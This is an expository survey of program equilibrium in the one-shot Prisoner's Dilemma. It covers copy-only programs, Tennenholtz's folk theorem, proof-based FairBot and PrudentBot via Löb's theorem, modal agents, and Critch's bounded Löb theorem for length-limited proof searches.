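# How much difference between programs conditional cooperation tolerates, by similarity threshold, proof and simulation

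## Programs that read each other, and cooperation with exact copies (1984–2004)

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives information about the other player's program (in the simplest case its complete text) and then chooses an action for the player who submitted it. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s. Much of their work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if both had cooperated. When programs can read each other, cooperation becomes possible even in a single round, because a program can make its cooperation depend on what it reads.

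Threshold programs cooperate with programs that are similar enough to themselves. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and the ε-grounded FairBot usually runs the other program and copies its action. An older and much stricter rule is to cooperate with exact copies and defect against everything else. It dates from 1984, and several people found it independently.

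### The dilemma without inspection

In the version of the game used throughout, the payoffs are as follows, with Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) builds the same table from a single number, G. Each player chooses either to give the other player G (cooperate) or to keep 1 (defect). The table here uses G = 3, but any G above 1 produces the same dilemma.

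Suppose first that neither program can see the other. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 4 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting pays 1 instead of 0. Defection is better by exactly 1 in both cases, which is what game theorists mean when they call it dominant. It follows that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, that is, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that defection guarantees at least 1 while cooperation can bring 0, though he takes dominance to be the most powerful of the arguments. (His own payoffs have G = 2, which changes nothing here.)

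An old argument for cooperating, which Howard traces to Anatol Rapoport in 1966, holds that two completely rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, much as two good students get the same answer to a sum. The players can then only get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so they should cooperate. Howard thought this a strange argument and did not want to settle the questions it raises about free will and backward causation, so he replaced the people with programs. A program need not be rational, and it can check whether it resembles its opponent, so nobody has to assume that it does. He took the idea from Ken Binmore, who had proposed studying players with their own code numbers written on their foreheads.

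### Program games and program equilibrium

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gave the subject its name and formal definitions. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that it or another program can read. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) uses a compact notation for the resulting game. If the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, Player 1's action is p₁(p₂), the output of p₁ when given p₂ as input, and Player 2's action is p₂(p₁). The table gives the payoffs. For example, if Player 1 submits CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and Player 2 submits DefectBot, which always defects, Player 1 gets 0 and Player 2 gets 4.

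This only makes sense if every program produces an action. Tennenholtz therefore uses a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Oesterheld also allows a rule that counts a program that never halts as defecting.

A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium with payoffs 1, 1, since no program can get more than 1 against one that defects whatever it reads. Two CooperateBots are not, because either player could get 4 by switching to DefectBot. Letting programs read each other therefore adds new equilibria but does not remove mutual defection.

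### The copy-only program

The simplest program that reaches one of the new equilibria is this:

```
if the other program's text = my text
    cooperate
else
    defect
```

Oesterheld credits the program that cooperates with exact copies of itself to Preston McAfee (1984), Howard, Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz. Howard learned of McAfee's unpublished paper only as his own was going to print. Sources differ on who deserves credit for the wider idea. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) attribute the concept to Howard and its further formalisation to Tennenholtz.

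Two copies of the program cooperate, and each player gets 3. This is an equilibrium because if Player 1 replaces the program with any other text, Player 2's program finds a mismatch and defects. Player 1's possible payoffs are then 0 and 1, in the right-hand column of the table, so the deviation earns at most 1 instead of 3. The proof holds regardless of what the new program does or how well it reasons.

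Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copy-only programs and five DefectBots each play the other nine programs once. A DefectBot gets 1 from every game, for a total of 9. A copy-only program gets 3 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 17 (13 with Howard's payoffs). A small group of invaders does no better against a population consisting only of copies.

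A program that checks for exact copies of itself cannot simply contain its own complete text, because that text would have to contain another complete copy, and so on without end. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by including a term in his language that refers to the program's own file. Howard solves it with a BASIC program that stores half of itself. The program has eighteen lines of instructions, followed by the same eighteen lines stored as data and a closing END. It compares the stored lines first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data. If everything matches, the opponent is a copy.

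### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Text comparison can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least the payoff that player can guarantee whatever the other does. In the running example this payoff is 1, because a player who defects never gets less, and an opponent who defects can prevent the player from getting more. The outcome 3, 3 is individually rational, but 4, 0 is not, because Player 2 gets less than 1. A folk theorem is a result that every individually rational outcome can be reached in some equilibrium. The best-known ones concern repeated games, where players can punish a defection in later rounds.

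Tennenholtz proved such a theorem for games that last one round. All players submit the same program text. It lists a strategy for each player, which may involve chance, and the strategies the others would use to punish that player by holding them down to the floor. When the program runs, it compares the other submitted texts with its own. If one differs, it carries out the punishment for the player who submitted it. Otherwise, it follows the strategy listed for the player it is acting for.

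In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment is defection, so a lopsided equilibrium is easy to construct. Suppose both players submit the same program, which defects if the other player's text differs from its own. If the texts match, it cooperates when acting for Player 1 and cooperates with probability 1/2 when acting for Player 2. Player 1 then gets 1.5 on average and Player 2 gets 3.5. This is still an equilibrium, because Player 1 would get at most 1 by submitting anything else.

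If Player 1 cooperates with probability p and Player 2 with probability q, Player 1's average payoff is 3q + (1 − p) and Player 2's is 3p + (1 − q). Both payoffs are at least 1 exactly when p ≤ 3q and q ≤ 3p, meaning that neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other. Every such pair of probabilities is therefore an equilibrium outcome for some common text, and no other pair is, because a player whose payoff fell below 1 would switch to DefectBot.

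The theorem requires the players to randomise independently, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) specify when they restate it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. This restriction matters in other kinds of games, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, so a shared coin would not make any new average payoffs possible.

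The theorem's breadth is also a weakness, because it gives the players no reason to settle on payoffs of 3, 3 over 1.5, 3.5 or even 1, 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists this abundance of equilibria among the obstacles to cooperation through full transparency. The construction also works only if the players submit the same text, character for character.

### One changed name

Suppose both players submit the copy-only program, but one names a variable `other` and the second names it `opponent`. Each program finds a mismatch, both defect, and each player gets 1. A reworded comment has the same effect. The program's tolerance, meaning how much the other program can differ before cooperation fails, is zero. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to one line creates a new type of program, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original.

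The result can be worse than mutual defection for one of the programs. Nakayama (2000), in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, considers a program that differs slightly in text from a copy-only program but responds to every opponent in the same way. It therefore cooperates with the original, but the original defects because their texts differ. With Nakayama's payoffs, which are those of the running example, the near-copy gets 0 and the original gets 4. This can happen when a program compares its opponent with a stored description of the original, and somebody adds a redundant instruction to the program without updating the description.

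Nakayama shows that comparing what programs do, instead of how they are written, cannot work in general, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function (a consequence of Rice's theorem). He instead fixes a list of instructions that have no effect, and his program cooperates if the two texts match after any such instructions at the end are removed. This allows for padding, but two programs whose remaining texts differ still defect against each other.

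Howard had suggested comparing less of the text. A program could compare only the subroutines that it and its opponent use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate if they match. The rest of the two programs could then differ freely. This also answers the complaint that two identical programs are one individual and are not playing a game. Howard noted that one can write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. Matching by text therefore does not require the programs to be alike, but their authors must know in advance exactly which text to expect.

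### Kinds of difference, and what to ask of a scheme

"Different" covers several things in these examples, and a scheme may tolerate one of them without tolerating the others.

| Kind of difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | The same instructions, with a variable renamed or a comment reworded |
| Method | One program looks for a proof about its opponent, while the other runs its opponent |
| Numerical parameters | Two threshold programs, one of which accepts a slightly larger difference |
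| Behaviour | One program cooperates with CooperateBot, while the other defects against it |

Programs that differ in method, parameters or behaviour also differ in their text, so the copy-only program rejects all four kinds of difference. But two programs can act alike in every encounter without sharing a line of code. Programs that run their opponents treat any two opponents that act the same in the same way, which Cooper and colleagues consider an advantage.

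Besides how much difference a scheme tolerates, it matters which programs it cooperates with, whether two players who submit it are in equilibrium, and what a hostile program can gain from it. A scheme can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, mutual cooperation between two CooperateBots is not an equilibrium, although mutual defection between two DefectBots is.

A program is exploitable if another program can defect against it while getting it to cooperate. CooperateBot is exploitable, but so are some programs that form equilibria. For example, suppose a program always cooperates with its copies and cooperates one time in ten with anything else. DefectBot earns an average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 against it. The program is exploitable because this is more than the 1 that DefectBot would get from mutual defection. Two copies are still in equilibrium, since each earns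 3 by cooperating and would get less by switching to DefectBot.

The copy-only program cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, and those programs cooperate too. Howard compares this with the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others with the label. A mutant that had the label but did not help others would prosper. In the copy-only program, the label is the text that determines the behaviour, so another program cannot have the label and behave differently.

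Protecting a program from exploitation is harder when it cooperates with more partners, which Howard called a genuine problem. He considered having a program simulate its opponent to predict its action, but two programs that both do this simulate each other forever. He found a way around this when one program runs on a faster computer, because it may have time to simulate the slower program to the end and copy its action. The slow program then gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so its author does best to make it cooperate.

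## Cooperation by proof with FairBot and PrudentBot (2013–2014)

Two programs that simulate each other never finish, which was Howard's difficulty. But one can often prove what a program will do from its code, without running it, for example that it prints only even numbers. In an unpublished 2012 draft, Vladimir Slepnev considered a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and showed that two such programs cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named the program FairBot and built a theory of similar programs around it. They began the work in April 2013 at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley.

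```
if PA proves that the other program cooperates with me
    cooperate
else
    defect
```

PA stands for Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. This version of FairBot searches all proofs, however long. Oesterheld points out that it is not a computer program in the usual sense, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a shorter presentation of the same work, therefore gives the program an oracle, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether a proof exists. Real programs have to limit the length of the proofs they search.

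### Peano Arithmetic and provability

PA consists of axioms about whole numbers, addition and multiplication, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A simple program can check such a list line by line.

PA only describes numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence and proof its own number, much as a computer stores a document as a string of digits. A claim about programs or proofs then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA can express.

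For any sentence φ, the sentence □φ states that PA has a proof of φ. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □φ from "PA proves φ", which is a claim people make about PA from outside. □φ is a sentence of PA itself, so it can appear as a line in one of PA's proofs. Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because PA can check a proof of φ.

PA is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally believe that it is both. But PA does not prove every true sentence, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that it cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem also applies to stronger systems built on PA, so any such system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

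### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, which turns out to be true but unprovable. In 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin posed a deceptively simple question inspired by this work. It concerns a sentence that asserts its own provability. Such a sentence could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, and its wording does not seem to settle which. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is provable. His theorem is more general:

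*If PA proves "□φ → φ", then PA proves φ.*

The arrow means "if … then". The condition does not always hold. Anything that a sound system proves is true, but PA cannot generally prove this about itself. For example, let φ be 0 = 1. The sentence "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove that unless it is inconsistent, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's, as Levine notes.

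One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's:

1. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Add "φ is false" to PA as a new axiom.
2. The enlarged system proves that PA has no proof of φ, because such a proof would make φ true.
3. If PA has no proof of φ, then adding "φ is false" cannot produce a contradiction, since deriving a contradiction from "φ is false" is a way of proving φ. The enlarged system can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
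4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. Adding "φ is false" to PA does produce a contradiction, which means that PA proves φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Take two FairBots, possibly written by different people. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

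1. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves B. PA can verify this from the two programs, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. PA therefore proves that if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as φ. So PA proves "A and B".

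Since the proof exists, each FairBot's search succeeds. Both cooperate, and each player gets 3.

The argument that the FairBots cooperate isn't circular, because it starts only from conditional statements about the code, which would be true even if both programs defected. Löb's theorem then gives the proof of cooperation that both programs need.

Two FairBots cooperate because a proof triggers cooperation and the lack of one triggers defection. This asymmetry rules out mutual defection, which seems just as consistent at first because both would defect if there were no proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a mirror image of FairBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Swapping the two actions throughout the argument above shows that two mirror FairBots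 defect against each other.

There is also a later argument that does not use Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* credits Andrew Critch with suggesting it, on the basis of a lemma by James Payor. Let x be the sentence "both programs cooperate", and suppose each program cooperates if PA proves □x → x. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* gives the proof in six lines:

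1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, because its conclusion is true.
2. So if x is provable, □x → x is provable.
3. By the programs' rule, if □x → x is provable, then x is true.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. PA has now proved □x → x, so it also proves that □x → x is provable.
6. By line 3, x is true, and both programs cooperate.

A similar rule for a single program is to cooperate if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, the other program cooperates". *Is there only one FairBot?* observes that this rule is equivalent to FairBot's, though it looks different.

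### Different languages and different axioms

The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses only one fact about their text, that PA can verify what each program does. LaVictoire and colleagues compare Howard's BASIC program with McAfee's copy-only program, specified in the language of recursion theory, a branch of mathematical logic. These two programs would defect against each other, but FairBots written in the same two languages cooperate.

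The FairBots do not need to use the same axioms. Suppose FairBot 1 searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent, while FairBot 2 uses PA plus an axiom stating that PA is inconsistent. Both systems prove everything PA proves, so a proof in PA is enough for either program. PA therefore still proves □A → B and □B → A, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. In general, Barasz and colleagues require a shared system for which Löb's theorem holds. Both programs' systems must prove everything the shared system proves, and the shared system must prove that they do.

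FairBot 2's false axiom can lead it to cooperate with a program that defects. Suppose its opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects. The opponent always defects, because PA has no such proof. But FairBot 2's axiom implies that PA does have one, so FairBot 2 finds a "proof" that the opponent will cooperate. FairBot 2 then cooperates and gets 0, while the opponent gets 4. FairBots with different axioms can cooperate with each other, but a FairBot that relies on a false axiom can be exploited.

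### Cooperation that PA cannot prove

FairBot's remaining demand is that PA can prove the other program's cooperation. It is not enough that the program cooperates. Consider this one:

```
if PA proves that 0 = 1
    defect
else
    cooperate
```

If PA is consistent, this program cooperates with every opponent, just as CooperateBot does. But to prove that the program cooperates, PA would have to prove that it contains no proof of 0 = 1, and Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof of its own consistency. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects, getting 4, while the program cooperates and gets 0. The example is a variation on an observation by Barasz and colleagues about DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot never cooperates, but cannot prove that there is no PA proof that it does.

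FairBot also defects against the mirror FairBot, even though the mirror FairBot cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for programs with equal limits on proof length, settling a question left open in 2022. They observed that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging the actions in two programs therefore exchanges the actions in their outcome. With FairBot and the mirror FairBot, the exchange just turns each program into the other, so one must cooperate and the other defect. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so the mirror FairBot is the one that cooperates.

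In both cases the missing proof does not lower FairBot's payoff, but it leaves the other player with 0. If the other program's cooperation also depends on FairBot's, neither cooperates, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

### Protection from exploitation

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it. If PA is sound, the other program does cooperate whenever FairBot does, so no program can exploit FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, and FairBot would cooperate even with DefectBot.

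Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. If Player 1 replaces FairBot with another program and Player 2's FairBot still cooperates, the new program must be cooperating too, and Player 1 gets 3. If Player 2's FairBot defects, Player 1 gets at most 1, so no replacement earns more than 3. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) covers the same equilibrium with general Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

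Two FairBots can also reach only mutual cooperation, whereas copy-only programs can support the lopsided outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. This advantage disappears in games with several attractive outcomes. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn such games into coordination or bargaining problems, and do not indicate how to resolve them.

### What FairBot forgoes against CooperateBot

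PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 3. FairBot would get 4 by defecting, because CooperateBot cooperates with every program.

Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot seems like a virtue, a way of repaying trust, only because it is too tempting to think of such programs as people. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for its mildness. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, because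 its cooperation would then be conditional. It would also be different if one cared about viruses as much as about friends, because that would change the payoffs.

This reply is convincing if the payoffs already include everything the players care about, as game theory assumes. Incentives give another reason to defect against CooperateBot. A player who expects to face FairBot gets 3 by submitting either FairBot or CooperateBot, so has no reason to prefer a program that can protect itself. FairBot against CooperateBot is also not an equilibrium, because FairBot's player would gain by switching to DefectBot.

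### PrudentBot and the need for PA+1

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect this extra payoff while still cooperating with FairBot and with itself:

```
if PA proves that the other program cooperates with me
and PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot
    cooperate
else
    defect
```

The added condition, the DefectBot test, checks whether the other program's cooperation depends on its opponent. CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

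FairBot should pass the DefectBot test, since it defects against DefectBot. It defects because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom and can therefore prove that FairBot defects. If the test used PA alone, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and its own copies, and each player would get 1.

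PrudentBot's four match-ups then go as follows.

**Against DefectBot.** PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot defects. Each player gets 1.

PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot. But CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 does not prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 4, while CooperateBot gets 0.

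When PrudentBot plays FairBot, FairBot passes the DefectBot test, and PA can check the PA+1 proof that shows this. PrudentBot therefore cooperates if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and FairBot applies the same rule to PrudentBot. These are the same two conditional statements as for two FairBots, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate and each gets 3.

Two copies of PrudentBot cooperate with each other, and each gets 3. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 proves that PA never proves this, so it also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, as PrudentBot requires of its opponents. The rest of the argument is the same as before.

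The table gives the payoffs, with those of the program on the left first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a PA proof that its opponent cooperates. The DefectBot test can only make it defect more often. Two PrudentBots are therefore also an equilibrium, as are a FairBot and a PrudentBot. Mennen's *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) gives the pair of FairBot and PrudentBot as an example of a strong Nash equilibrium, in which players cannot all do better even by switching programs together.

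The DefectBot test makes PrudentBot less tolerant than FairBot. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit this program. It cooperates with its copies and with FairBot. It defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore defects against the program, and each player gets 1 instead of 3.

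Barasz and colleagues suggest running the DefectBot test in a stronger system. They define PA+2 as PA+1 plus an axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and define PA+3 and later systems the same way. With PA+2, PrudentBot would cooperate with the program in the comment. Stronger systems let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming exploitable, because it still requires a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates.

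### Modal agents

Finding a separate proof for every pair of programs would be slow, so Barasz and colleagues defined a class of programs, called modal agents, for which a computer can work out the result of any match-up.

A modal agent decides using only facts about what is provable concerning how its opponent acts towards it or towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. More exactly, its rule can be written as a formula built from □ and logical words such as "and", "not" and "if", with every mention of the opponent's actions inside a □. An agent has rank 0 if its tests use no other agents. FairBot has rank 0, while PrudentBot has rank 1 because it tests how its opponent acts towards DefectBot.

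Modal agents respond in the same way to any two opponents if PA can prove that those opponents always act alike, however much their text differs. The copy-only program is therefore not a modal agent, since a change in its opponent's wording is enough to make it defect.

To find the outcome of a match-up, one writes down both programs' rules and looks for actions that satisfy both. A theorem of provability logic, the logic of □, guarantees exactly one solution. One way to find it is to give each sentence a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every sentence that starts with □ is true there, including "PA proves 0 = 1". Level 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot disprove. The values eventually stop changing, and the final ones give the programs' actual actions.

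When FairBot plays PrudentBot, FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that PrudentBot cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves both that FairBot cooperates and that, if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot. The condition "if PA is consistent" has the same effect as looking for the second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent.

| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
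|---|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | true | false | false |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false |
| If PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true |

The third row is an "if" sentence, and it is true at level 0 because its condition, that PA is consistent, is false there. Both parts of PrudentBot's rule therefore hold at every level. FairBot's rule does too, so both programs cooperate.

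If the DefectBot test used only PA, it would require □(FairBot defects against DefectBot). The statement inside the box is false at level 0, so the test would fail at every level from 1 upwards. PrudentBot would then defect from level 1 and FairBot from level 2.

LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that efficiently decides match-ups between modal agents. Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns (2026) has since formalised these agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

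Barasz and colleagues also proved that PrudentBot needs a third program for its test. If PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, then that agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with any program that PA proves to cooperate with it, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. A rank-0 agent uses only what PA proves about its opponent's action towards it, so it cannot treat the two differently. An agent can tell them apart only by examining how they act towards a third program.

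### No program does best against every opponent

Barasz and colleagues give a short proof that no program does as well as possible against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while a differently written program that always defects gets 4. Luca Anderlini and David Canning had already published related impossibility results in the early 1990s.

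Modal agents cannot recognise X by its text, as that opponent does, but restricting the game to modal agents does not remove the problem. If two modal agents X and Y act differently against at least one modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. As *Modal combat* points out, a program that defects against DefectBot cannot get TrollBot to cooperate.

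PrudentBot does not always do better than FairBot. Against a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and defects otherwise, FairBot gets 3 and PrudentBot gets 1, because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. That defection earns PrudentBot one extra point against CooperateBot, but it can lose two points against a third program that punishes it.

Whether a program is exploitable can also depend on which opponents the game allows. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, so it acts as FairBot does against every opponent. But another program can recognise FairBot by its text, cooperate with it and defect against everything else. JustBot cooperates with such a program and gets 0. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because modal agents must treat JustBot and FairBot alike.

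The last obstacle is the strength of the opponent's proof system, and it arises without punishment or text recognition. Barasz and colleagues define a program called WaitFairBot for each whole number K. It cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the other program cooperates with WaitFairBot. PA+K is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, so an opponent needs a stronger system to prove that WaitFairBot cooperates.

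A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) can cooperate with WaitFairBot, but it fails against versions with a higher K. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot likewise fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, but they omit the full proof because of its length. CooperateBot gets 3 against every version because its cooperation is provable even in PA.

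These results do not rule out a weaker standard. Barasz and colleagues argued that TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, and that PrudentBot is in a sense "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. They could not state this as a precise criterion and listed finding one as an open problem.

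## Proofs of limited length between programs that differ (2016–2022)

The FairBot of 2014 cannot run on a real computer, because it has to consider proofs of every length. A program that simply tried longer and longer proofs would search forever against DefectBot. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that gives up at a fixed length:

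```
if a proof of at most k characters shows that the other program cooperates with me
    cooperate
else
    defect
```

Only finitely many texts have at most k characters, and a program can check mechanically whether each is a valid proof, so FairBot(k) always halts. FairBot(10) defects even against an opponent as simple as CooperateBot, because nobody can prove in ten characters that CooperateBot cooperates.

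Two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate once k is large enough. The 2014 argument does not establish this, because it shows that a proof exists but not how long it is. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself. Defection seems inevitable because each copy must find a proof that the other cooperates, and a proof that followed one search into the other and back again would never fit into k characters.

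### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate", and a limit f(k) on proof length, which for FairBot is k. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k at once, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true". Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

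The proof system must be able to describe every computable function, and it must allow abbreviations, so that a long expression needs writing out only once. It must also write numbers compactly, as ordinary digits do, so that the length of a number grows with its logarithm. Finally, if a sentence has a proof of n characters, the system must be able to prove that it has one, using at most E(n) characters. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system. His theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k.

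The proof then goes like this:

1. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). Construct a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. The system can prove that it does in at most E(g(k)) characters. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than f(k) when k is large.
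3. By assumption, a proof of p(k) that short makes p(k) true. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. This is exactly what ψ(k) states, so the system has now proved ψ(k) for all large k at once.
4. That general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to one particular k mainly means writing out k, so the length of the result grows only like log k. For large k it is below g(k).
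5. The condition in ψ(k) therefore holds, and p(k) follows.

The size of k matters because of step 4. If k is smaller than the fixed part of the proof, each FairBot's search can end before finding the proof, and both defect. But raising k from a million to a billion lets the search cover proofs up to 999 million characters longer, while writing the number k takes only three more decimal digits. Above some threshold the proof always fits within the limit, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

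The published proof had a gap that went unnoticed until 2026. Levine reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems, and that Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. The correction appears to concern the comparison of lengths in step 2. f(k) must eventually exceed the other lengths, and the proof system must be able to prove that it does. The result for two FairBots still holds, and Duclaux and colleagues have since proved it for a specific proof system.

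### Equilibrium at different limits

If the proof system is sound, FairBot(k) is as unexploitable as the original FairBot for every k, so two FairBots with a large k again form a program equilibrium.

A pair of FairBots with a smaller limit may not be an equilibrium. Suppose k is large enough for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, but too small for the proof that two FairBots cooperate. Two copies of FairBot(k) then get 1 each, and either player could get 3 by switching to CooperateBot.

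Critch also considers an objection from cause and effect. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, so neither answer can affect the other. The objection is that a player would therefore gain by having the program print "defect" and collecting 4. But this would require a different program, and the other FairBot reads its opponent's text before answering. It would find no proof of cooperation and defect too.

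### Programs with different text and different limits

Critch's robust cooperation criterion covers programs that are not copies. It applies to programs that he calls fair. A fair program cooperates whenever a proof within its length limit shows that the opponent cooperates with it, and the proof system must be able to prove that the program follows this rule. The length limit is k plus an allowance, which increases with the length of the opponent's text. (Critch writes the allowance as G, which has nothing to do with the payoff G.)

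By the criterion, any two fair programs with a large enough allowance have a threshold r, and they cooperate whenever both of their limits, m and n, are above r.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages, search for proofs in different orders, and have limits any distance apart. But both must be fair with respect to the same proof system, and r depends on the pair of programs. Critch proves that r exists but doesn't calculate it.

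A fair program can still be exploited. Even CooperateBot is fair, because it cooperates whether or not there is a proof. FairBot is safe because it also defects when it finds no proof.

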